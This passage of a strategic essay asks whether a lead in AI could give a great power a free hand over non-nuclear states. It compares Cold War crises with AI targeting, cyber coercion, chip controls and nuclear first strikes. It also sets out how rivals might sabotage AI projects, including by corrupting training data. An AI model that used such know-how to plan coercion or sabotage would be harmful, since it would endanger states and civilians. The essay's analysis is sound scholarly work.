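Rusk would have rejected the word "concession". He denied any understanding with Moscow, and he could have added that a government concedes nothing by avoiding a disastrous war. That fairly describes American motives. But restraint becomes a tacit concession when the other side comes to rely on it, and a rival can rely on it as easily whether it comes from fear or agreement.

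Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders relied on the precedent of Western restraint in Hungary when they acted in Europe. In July 1968 Gromyko told the Politburo that there was no danger of a large war, and on the night of the invasion Dobrynin read Johnson a message based on the assumption that no American interest was at stake. Western conduct over Hungary was an obvious reason for such confidence, although we can only infer that Gromyko had it in mind. But Brezhnev still worried about a clash with the West twelve years after Hungary, so he probably did not regard 1956 as permission. By December 1981 Politburo members could discuss the consequences of invading Poland without mentioning Western armies.

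Western restraint could lead Soviet leaders to expect milder consequences for acting on their claim to Eastern Europe, but it did not create that claim. Kramer describes the Brezhnev Doctrine as a statement of attitudes that had developed since Stalin's time, before the West had shown what it would do about Hungary.

The clearest case of a Soviet leader drawing a conclusion from American inaction comes from Asia. By Kramer's account, Stalin decided after the Berlin blockade that military probes in Europe were too dangerous. But the United States had not intervened to stop the communists from winning China's civil war, and by late 1949 he suspected that "the Americans are afraid of a war" in East Asia. Acheson's speech about the defence perimeter and reports from Soviet spies strengthened this impression. On 30 January 1950 Stalin offered to discuss an attack on South Korea with the North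 Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, after repeatedly refusing him the year before.

Kim used the same argument when he came to Moscow that spring. "America lost a giant, China, but still did not intervene," he said, so it would not fight over somewhere as small as Korea. Stalin agreed to the attack but told Kim he would do nothing to help if the Americans hit North Korea hard. North Korea invaded on 25 June, and within a week Truman had ordered American troops into the war.

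## What an AI lead could add to power over non-nuclear countries

To have a free hand, a great power needs its rivals to hold back and must be able to impose its will on the smaller country. By 1981, Soviet leaders doubted that they could do this in Poland without too much harm to the Soviet Union. An AI leader might be able to do it with less harm to itself by using AI-enabled military force or cyber operations, or by controlling the chips, computing capacity and models that the target depends on.

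### Military force

American forces attacked Iran, a non-nuclear state, in February 2026. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes how they chose their targets. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's data software and Anthropic's model Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. In tests, 20 people using Maven had matched the speed of the 2,000-person targeting team in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

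Maven shortens the time between collecting intelligence and deciding what to bomb. It does not supply aircraft, missiles or nearby bases, so AI accounts for only part of the difference from 2003. For coercion, needing fewer people may matter more than acting faster. In interviews for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper for OpenAI, senior national security figures warned that AI could make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A government that can send machines instead of conscripts has one less reason to hesitate before using force against a country like Poland.

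A targeted country can use AI too. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, is using it against Russia, which does. Its more advanced drones lock on to a target with an on-board camera and computer, so they can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. According to Späth, Ukraine's army became the first to seize an enemy position using only unmanned machines in April 2026.

An air campaign is as hard to hide as tanks in Budapest, so it gives other powers the same clear occasion to respond. It may also fail to produce political control. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the United States lost to its enemies in Vietnam and to the Taliban in Afghanistan despite unquestioned technological dominance over both.

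AI might have reduced American casualties in those wars and so prolonged public support for them, but it would not obviously have given Saigon or Kabul a government that could survive without American troops. The Soviet army had a milder form of this problem in 1968, when it occupied Czechoslovakia quickly but could not find anyone to lead the government it wanted. AI surveillance might help an occupier more than AI targeting. Israel's Lavender system flagged tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. An occupier could use similar software to find the organisers of a movement like Solidarity, but the occupier would still need local people to run the country. An AI leader that only wanted to punish a country or destroy its weapons would have an easier task.

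### Cyber operations

In a cyber operation, attackers look for flaws in the software that runs a country's power grid, banks or ministries. They use a flaw to get in, then stay hidden until their government wants to cause damage. AI speeds up the search for flaws. An AI leader could, for example, cause a short blackout and threaten a longer one unless the target's government gives way.

A government that shows how it can shut down a power grid also shows the target what to repair. Threats of invasion don't have this weakness. Brezhnev could hold an exercise in Czechoslovakia in June 1968 to show his army's strength, and he still had the army afterwards. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that secret capabilities can lose their value once the other side knows about them. A large AI lead might overcome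 this problem. If the leader finds new flaws faster than the target can repair old ones, it loses little by revealing one.

Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The target can use AI to check its own software, and it can also disconnect important systems from outside networks and keep manual controls. The attacker has to keep its access secret for months and cannot fully test an attack without revealing itself.

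The best-known cyber attack on a non-nuclear state was Stuxnet, a computer worm built to cripple Iran's nuclear programme. Pimpale cites former CIA director Michael Hayden's view that Israel slowed the programme more by assassinating scientists than by cyber attacks. Stuxnet was sabotage rather than a threat, so it is only indirect evidence about coercion, but it suggests that a determined government can absorb a good deal of such damage.

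Cyber coercion is much less visible than tanks. The public may not know whether an attack or a fault caused a blackout, and other governments may be unsure whom to blame. This makes a foreign military response less likely. But to get the target's government to comply, the AI leader has to tell it who is making the threat and what they want, and that government can then publish the threat.

### Chips, computing capacity and models

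A country that runs its banks, ministries and army on imported AI gives the supplying country a way to hurt it, and the harm grows with its reliance on that AI. The supplier's government can delay chip licences, restrict the use of data centres or order a company to cut off access to its model.

Few countries can avoid this. Späth cites estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92 per cent of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML supplies nearly all the machines that print circuits onto them. Those machines contain American parts, which helped Washington press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China. Späth concludes that countries other than the United States and China cannot secure every part of the supply chain and can only choose between forms of "managed dependency".

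A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how such control works. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. The threshold for "significant" is low, roughly the capacity of 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies and others from evading existing controls by renting computers in third countries.

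The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, none of which has nuclear weapons. Washington cited the risk that the chips would end up in China and made no demand on the five governments. But the rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can, which will tend to make Brazil more dependent on American companies.

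Those companies can act independently of the state. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that they could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. He also recounts that the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and labelled it a supply chain risk while using its model in operations in Iran. An AI leader may be unable to carry out its threats if its main suppliers object to the policy.

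A targeted country's best reply is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Once a government has a copy, nobody can withdraw it. Späth finds that open models have consistently caught up with the leading ones within months, and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Hugging Face, which distributes such models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular ones, so a country that Washington cuts off may have a second supplier of chips.

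Open models weaken the leader's control over software more than its control over hardware. A country still needs chips to run them, and Späth notes that complex tasks done by AI agents take much more computing than simple questions. A model that is a few months old may be good enough for a tax office but not for defending a power grid against attacks that use a newer one.

Advanced chips are harder to replace than the pipeline technology Reagan tried to restrict in 1982, so Washington now has more leverage. But each time it uses this leverage, it gives other countries more reason to look for different suppliers.

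Exploiting another country's dependence is the least dramatic form of coercion. The November rule was public, but when officials fail to grant a licence, there are no crowds or burning tanks, and no obvious moment for a rival to send troops. This kind of coercion also works slowly and probably achieves less. The threat of losing access might change a government's policy on trade or telecommunications. But a ruling party seems unlikely to give up power to keep its access to chips, and giving up power is closer to what Moscow demanded of Nagy and Dubček.

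### How far ahead the leaders are

Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI models at about seven months. The gap in computing hardware is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, it would grow four- or fivefold by early 2028, while Horinger's would not quite double.

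Two data centres are a poor measure of two countries, but broader figures also favour the United States. Segal puts its share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent in May 2025, against 15 per cent for China. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's chip production with that of Huawei, which is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and should have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each unit of memory should grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

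A hardware gap of this size has so far produced a gap of only months between the best models. Pimpale thinks AI companies stay close to one another mainly because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, and because weaker companies train their models on the output of stronger ones. Chinese companies have also rented computers abroad, which the November rule is meant to stop. If the rule works, the gap between models may widen.

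A lead in AI models also matters little until an army can use them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI was like someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. He said AI's effect on the military depended mainly on how well the military absorbed the technology.

The United States and China are both far ahead of small non-nuclear countries in AI. The gap between the two matters to these countries mostly because it determines whether they have a second supplier. China can offer good open models, but it has so few chips of its own that it may have little hardware to spare.

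### Why nuclear weapons change the problem

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that an AI leader could win wars in third countries even if every rival kept a working nuclear arsenal, because extended deterrence, the threat of nuclear war to protect another country, is often not credible. For example, if China won the AI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The paper goes too far in saying that nuclear powers generally make no nuclear threats over such conflicts. American planners were ready to make one over Yugoslavia in 1968, although it would have been largely a bluff.

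The leader also needs much less from its technology against a non-nuclear state. If American planners missed a target in Iran one day, they could try again the next. But a single submarine missed in a strike on a nuclear state can carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but can do very little to make it give way on anything it cares about.

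An AI leader can therefore coerce a non-nuclear state even if it cannot prevent nuclear retaliation, as long as its rivals stay out. If it could also disarm those rivals, it would not have to rely on their restraint.

### Three ways to undermine a second strike

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology and national security, describe three ways a state might do this. It could destroy a rival's whole arsenal, disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the rival's missiles after launch. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, though they say they are very uncertain.

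To destroy the arsenal, the attacker would have to find every submarine at sea and every truck-mounted missile. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for submarine wakes. But radar hardly penetrates seawater, submarines are very quiet, and the search would cover tens of millions of square miles. During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines well for a time, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but never well enough to destroy them all at once.

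AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because it can search huge numbers of satellite images for vehicles whose appearance is known. The defender can counter this cheaply, even without equally good AI, by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks on command systems the most plausible use of AI and the hardest to assess. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyber attack might still delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more weapons, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real network, because the rival might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war. Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed,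 and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

Missile defence has about half an hour to stop warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound among cheap decoys. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, a warhead targeted by six interceptors has about a 0.8 per cent chance (0.45⁶) of getting through. Firing six at each of the 200 warheads on one submarine would take 1,200 interceptors, and there would still be about a four-in-five chance that at least one warhead got through. Even a perfect defence against missiles would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

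Political doubts add to the technical ones. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and then risk the country on it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb.

### Pimpale's case that a large lead could succeed

Pimpale is more willing to believe that a first strike could work. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that an attacker would have to stop the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks cost, rather than physics, has made this impossible. AI could cut the cost by doing most of the engineering and administrative work.

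The attacker would then build large fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. A strike would be easiest in peacetime and without warning, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases and only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes.

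He estimates a country could do all this two to five years after it gained a sufficient AI lead. He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. In the scenario, AI does almost all routine office work and most programming, and the armed forces and their suppliers use it as fully as they can. The leader is either the United States or China. He largely leaves out British and French nuclear forces, although an attack on the United States could bring them in.

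AI might not make interceptors cheap enough to reverse the attacker's cost advantage. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor that costs $10 million has to stop a missile that costs $1 million, and AI reverses the advantage by cutting the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. Yet in the same article he predicts that AI could reduce military costs by a factor of ten, which would only make the two prices equal. The accounts he cites from two rocket companies suggest that even a factor of ten would be difficult. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. Any further savings would have to come from materials, components and assembly. Pimpale expects components to become much cheaper too, since much of their price pays for design and testing,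 and in his longer essay he writes of savings of "orders of magnitude", but he has not shown that the savings would be that large.

His timetable also requires a lasting lead. He does not say how large a "sufficient" lead is, so it is unclear when the two to five years would begin. A rival only seven months behind would have similar AI long before the leader finished building, and could use it to design decoys and quieter submarines. Pimpale replies that AI will speed up AI research, so a lead could grow, and that the leader could respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous periods could arise if AI improves faster than states can adapt. The two disagree mainly about how quickly a government could turn better AI into equipment it trusts. Even if AI advances faster than Pimpale expects, the leader would still have to launch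 the satellites and test the interceptors.

### Damage limitation

A first strike that destroyed some but not all of an enemy's nuclear weapons could still limit the damage from retaliation. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute about the value of such damage limitation. Most academic specialists think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would hardly matter, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long believed instead that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a country able to limit its losses can make more believable threats.

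Suppose an AI leader assigns a value of 10 to controlling a distant country, 0 to giving up and −990 to a war in which a rival's 300 nuclear weapons all reach it. Its critical risk, the highest chance of war it would accept, is 1 per cent. Now suppose AI lets it destroy 295 of the 300 weapons. If the harm fell in proportion, war would be worth −16.5 and the leader would accept a risk of about 38 per cent, which would make it very hard to deter.

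But the harm would not fall in proportion to the number of weapons, because the rival would aim its last five at the largest cities. If those five did a fifth of the original damage, the critical risk would be only about 5 per cent. Even if harm did fall in proportion, a one-in-ten chance that the technology failed and the strike achieved nothing would cut the critical risk from 38 per cent to about 8. Damage limitation could therefore lead an AI leader to accept several times more risk over a country of modest value, but the leader would still be far from safe.

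To make a rival yield, the leader also has to convince it that the advantage exists. Winter-Levy points out that a rival might not notice if AI improved the analysis of intelligence the leader already collects, since there would be no new satellites or sensors. A rival that did not notice would not build more decoys, but it would also have no new reason to back down. If the leader revealed the advantage, the rival could start hiding its weapons better.

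## Whether nuclear-armed rivals would stand aside for an AI leader

In 1956 the United States led in technology, but its lead in nuclear weapons did not enable it to free Hungary. The Soviet Union gained a free hand there despite being the weaker nuclear power, which is the main difficulty in using Hungary to predict what an AI leader could do. Moscow had troops in Hungary, a larger stake there than its rivals, and enough nuclear weapons to make a war disastrous for them. An AI leader would probably have nuclear weapons too, but it might have no army in a country it newly wanted to control, and no larger stake there than its rivals. Any claim that an AI lead would work as Soviet power did in 1956 or 1968 therefore rests on analogy.

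Great powers can already attack some non-nuclear countries without meeting another great power's army. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in January 2026 and attacked Iran in February. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes Maduro as a former ally of China and Russia, and notes that China lost a key oil supplier when the United States blockaded Iran. Neither China nor Russia went to war for Venezuela or Iran. The United States had the world's leading AI by then, but it had invaded Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003 before it had that lead. Russia has fought in Ukraine since 2022 without facing a Western army, although *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Charles Ferguson, 2026) judges Russia to be worse placed for AI-driven warfare than any other major power.

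It is harder to say whether an AI lead would make rivals give up countries they would otherwise have defended. The lead would have to change what the rivals stood to lose or how likely they thought war was.

### An occupied bloc and a new target

| Condition | Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 | A country an AI leader newly wants to control |
|---|---|---|
| Armies | Soviet troops in the country or around it | Leader's troops probably elsewhere |
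| Past conduct | The West had left Soviet control unopposed since the 1940s | No such record |
| Who would have to shoot first | The West | The leader, if it used its army |
| What the dominant power could lose | Its bloc | A gain it has never had |
| What rivals could lose | Little that they already had | Possibly their place in the AI race |
| Treaty with a rival | None | Depends on the country |
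| Visible limit | The edge of the Soviet bloc | Unclear |

An AI leader would be worse placed than Moscow on most of these conditions. The position of the armies matters a great deal, because a rival that wanted to protect a country from an AI leader could send its own troops there first, as Khrushchev did in Cuba. The leader would then have to decide whether to kill them. But the rival would have to act early and get the threatened government's consent, and its troops would not help against a blackout or a refused chip licence.

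Moscow could also judge the West's likely response from years of its conduct, which by 1968 included standing aside in Hungary. An AI leader moving against a new country would have no such precedent. It would have to guess how its rivals would respond, as Stalin did when he approved the attack on South Korea, and they would have to guess how far it meant to go.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of the river in Schelling's map game or of the line where the armies stopped in 1945. A country today may run its banks on American models and its phone network on Chinese equipment, so rivals would struggle to agree, even tacitly, whose sphere it was in.

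The countries that most resemble Hungary and Czechoslovakia are the AI leader's own allies. An American ally that relies on American troops, chips and models would get little help from Russia or China if Washington turned on it. Early in 2026 President Trump insisted that the United States should control Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, which is a NATO member. *How Trump, Xi and Putin want to divide up the world map* (Cook, 2026) reports that this caused panic in the alliance, and that in September Trump settled for a deal that gave the United States more security rights there. Denmark was never as isolated as Hungary, because two other NATO members, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. But the dispute shows that a nuclear-armed protector can pressure a country that no rival power would consider defending.

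### How much risk each side would accept

Critical risk gives a rough way to combine these conditions. All the values here are invented.

| Government | Prevailing | Yielding | War | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leader seeking a new gain | 20 | 0 | −980 | 2% |
| The same, with damage limitation | 20 | 0 | −380 | 5% |
| Power holding its bloc | 0 | −200 | −1,000 | 20% |
| The same, with damage limitation | 0 | −200 | −400 | 50% |
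| Distant rival | 10 | 0 | −990 | 1% |
| Rival that fears the gain will add to the lead | 110 | 0 | −990 | 10% |

A leader seeking a new gain accepts twice as much risk of war as its distant rival, but both accept very little. No government can estimate the chance of war to within one percentage point, so the rival might easily stand firm when the leader expected it to yield. A power holding its bloc accepts 20 times as much risk as the distant rival, which leaves far more room for error in these estimates.

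In this model, damage limitation cuts the loss from war from 1,000 to 400, which multiplies critical risk by two and a half. It rises from 20 to 50 per cent for a power holding its bloc, but only from 2 to 5 per cent for a leader seeking a new gain. An AI lead that reduced the harm from nuclear retaliation would therefore do more to secure an existing sphere of influence than to create a new one.

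If the rival fears that the leader would use the country to get further ahead, and so values saving it at 110 instead of 10, the rival's critical risk rises to 10 per cent. But a country that useful would be worth more to the leader too. If the leader's gain also rose by 100, to 120, it would accept a risk of about 11 per cent, or 27 per cent if damage limitation again removed three-fifths of its loss from war. Both sides would then care a great deal about the outcome, whereas in Hungary only Moscow did. That crisis would be more dangerous than the one in 1956, and the leader could not count on its rival to back down.

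### Why a rival might stand aside

A rival might stand aside for the same reason Eisenhower did, to avoid risking nuclear war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable tasks, would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. His reasons are much the same as Winter-Levy's. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This argument is reassuring for nuclear powers but not for other countries, because a rival that fought to defend them would still risk nuclear war.

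The leader could also use less visible coercion, such as cyber attacks and withheld chip licences, to avoid forcing its rivals to decide whether to respond. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that attackers may be able to hide cyber attacks, sabotage and assassinations, which weakens any threat to punish them. He is discussing attacks on AI projects, but a government trying to protect a small country would face the same problem.

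But a rival could help the target without going to war, by repairing its networks and supplying models, chips or drones. Western governments have armed Ukraine without fighting for it, whereas Washington sent the Hungarians no arms in 1956. A rival that followed the Ukraine example would still leave the leader a free hand, since no foreign army would resist it, but could make that free hand much less useful.

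How much less useful depends partly on whether AI favours large countries over small ones. Charles Ferguson thinks it does, and calls the opposite view "flatly wrong". He expects huge drone fleets controlled by military AI to replace today's fragmented drone warfare, much as a few giant firms took over the early internet. He thinks Russia has failed in Ukraine through incompetence, and that the United States lost to Iran because its forces were obsolete. He may be right about the future, but his two main examples are wars in which a nuclear power failed to subdue a non-nuclear country. American production is also far below the scale he expects. He estimates that the Pentagon's plan to make 300,000 drones by 2027 amounts to about a twentieth of Ukraine's output. China is likely to make between 8 and 15 million this year, so a Chinese lead in AI would test his forecast sooner than an American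 one.

Treaties would restrain a Chinese AI leader more than an American one. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and several others, and keeps troops in many of them. Many of the countries China might most want to control therefore have American guarantees, and some have American soldiers. China's only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, which has its own nuclear weapons, and Russia's are with North Korea and a few former Soviet republics, so most non-nuclear countries outside the American alliances would have no nuclear-armed protector if the United States led. The American guarantees could weaken, however. Cook reports that Washington is signalling plans to move forces from Europe to the Indo-Pacific, which would help Japan but make the promise to Estonia or Poland less visible.

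### An exchange of spheres

A rival might also stand aside in return for a free hand of its own. The Cold War records contain little sign of such a deal between Washington and Moscow, but some of today's leaders talk about their regions in ways that would fit one. According to Cook, the US government said in its National Security Strategy of late 2025 that it would "assert and enforce" Trump's addition to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 claim that outside powers should keep out of the Americas. In January 2026 Trump said that American dominance in the Western Hemisphere would "never be questioned again".

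David Dunn, a professor of international politics at the University of Birmingham, told Cook that Vladimir Putin would love others to recognise his sway over the former Soviet Union and former Warsaw Pact countries. Dunn also thinks Xi Jinping regards Taiwan and parts of the South China Sea as belonging to Beijing's sphere. In recent American-led peace talks, Russia reportedly argued that NATO should pull back from Eastern and Central Europe.

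Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a summit some had already named Yalta 2.0. The text they issued, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on reforming the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. It contains nothing on spheres of influence, Ukraine, Taiwan or AI. Croucher is scathing about the declaration and thinks a Yalta-style division of the world would at least have been tangible.

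A tacit concession would not appear in a public declaration, so the lack of any mention there proves little. The powers' conduct is better evidence, and it does not look like an exchange of concessions. According to Croucher, Putin and Trump both raised Ukraine at Shenzhen but reached no agreement on it. Dunn expects the United States to make no concessions to Russia or China, because it wants its own sphere while continuing to operate in everyone else's. *Spheres of Influence Won't Help the US* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026) argues that the United States has more to lose than Russia or China from sacrificing small nations to please large ones.

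An AI lead would make a bargain over spheres of influence harder to keep. In Cold War Europe each side could defend its own half, so neither had much to gain by breaking the bargain. An AI leader whose advantage was growing might expect to take later what it had conceded now, and its rivals would know this. A rival that was falling behind could still want a bargain quickly, before its position got worse, but it would have little means of enforcing one.

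### Gains that add to the lead

When the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian revolution, it restored a position Moscow had held for a decade, and the West lost no strength. An AI leader, by contrast, might grow stronger with each success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that national power will come to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If so, a country that makes chips, or has the land and electricity for large data centres, would be worth much more to the leader than Hungary was to anyone outside the Soviet bloc.

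Taiwan is the obvious example because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China gained control of Taiwan's factories in working order, it could wipe out much of the American advantage in hardware. The United States has no treaty obliging it to fight for Taiwan, but it has far more to lose there than it had in Budapest or Prague.

Few other countries matter this much. Control of Venezuela, for example, would add little to anyone's lead in AI, so China can let it go without falling behind. Rivals who fear a growing lead should therefore resist over only a handful of countries, which leaves most of the others no safer. But the leader could take many small steps, none worth a war, and end up too strong to oppose. To prevent this, rivals might attack the source of the lead instead of defending individual countries.

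### Sabotaging AI projects

If a state tries to gain a monopoly of the most powerful AI, Hendrycks and colleagues expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other. The rivals have a motive because a leader that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control can dictate terms to everyone else.

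A rival would start by spying on the developer's staff and their messages. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performed badly. If that was not enough, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it. The last steps would be to bomb the data centre and to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

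Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not prevent all this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or insiders could still damage it. They want the great powers to understand each other's likely steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that an attack on one project does not grow into a general war.

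The proposal offers small countries less protection than it appears to. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. They propose sabotage mainly to prevent a monopoly. Subnuclear dominance is enough to give a leader a free hand over non-nuclear countries, and the leader could pursue it while assuring its rivals that their own survival was safe. Dobrynin gave Johnson much the same assurance on the night the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia.

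They do write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which would cover both. A rival watching a training run could not easily tell what the finished system could do, so it might sabotage a project that threatened only third countries. But bombing a data centre on the leader's soil would be a more direct act of war than sending troops to a third country that had asked for them. A government that would not accept a 1 per cent risk of war for that country would hardly bomb a data centre for its sake.

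Secret sabotage is more plausible because it carries less risk of war. But it would mainly delay the next system, and the leader's army would keep the models it was already using.

The history that Hendrycks and colleagues cite also gives mixed support. They mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Washington attacked neither country, and both built large nuclear arsenals. The Stuxnet worm is a better precedent for covert sabotage, though it only slowed Iran's nuclear programme.

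Fear could still lead a government to launch an attack it would reject if it were calm. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is impossible, a government may panic because it thinks its rival is about to manage one. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a government may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

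That possibility gives an AI leader a reason to be careful with small countries. If it shut down one country's power grid, every rival would learn what the leader could do to theirs. A leader that took the threat of sabotage seriously might use its advantage sparingly, or in ways that reveal little about it.

### If threatened countries sought nuclear weapons

A country that expects nobody to fight for it may build its own nuclear weapons. Even a small arsenal would help deter a leader. If the leader gained 20 from controlling the country, and a war would leave it 200 worse off than success, it would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of war. Losing a few cities could easily do that much harm. France tested its first bomb in 1960, partly because of the doubts about American protection that Schelling heard from Frenchmen.

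The dangerous period comes before the weapons are ready, when the AI leader has a strong reason to attack and AI may help it find hidden plants. Charles Ferguson writes that Iran had reached the brink of nuclear-weapons capability before the American attack. Since this did not protect Iran, other governments could conclude either that such a programme invites an attack or that Iran should have completed its weapons sooner.

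Japan and South Korea have advanced nuclear industries and could build a bomb quickly, but they would probably try only if they stopped believing in their American guarantees. A poor country without a protector has more reason to want nuclear weapons but would take much longer to get them, so it might be tempted by biological or chemical weapons, which could be quicker to develop. Fearon worries that advanced AI will make these weapons easier for small groups to develop, and it could help small governments in the same way.

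Nuclear-armed rivals might not welcome any of this, even if it hindered the leader. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature on 1 July 1968, seven weeks before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The invasion delayed American ratification, but the treaty came into force in 1970. At Shenzhen the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A rival could therefore decline to defend a threatened country and also oppose its efforts to defend itself.

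### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026 while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi then visited the White House and urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they did not make clear which incidents would count. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

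After the Shenzhen summit in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He told an interviewer that this agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead over China. His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

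These agreements contain no concessions about third countries. A rule that humans must make the decision would not have helped Hungary or Czechoslovakia, since Soviet leaders ordered both invasions themselves. The incident channel might stop a malfunction or a misread cyber attack from turning into a war. That would make it a little safer for a rival to resist the leader and for the leader to apply pressure.

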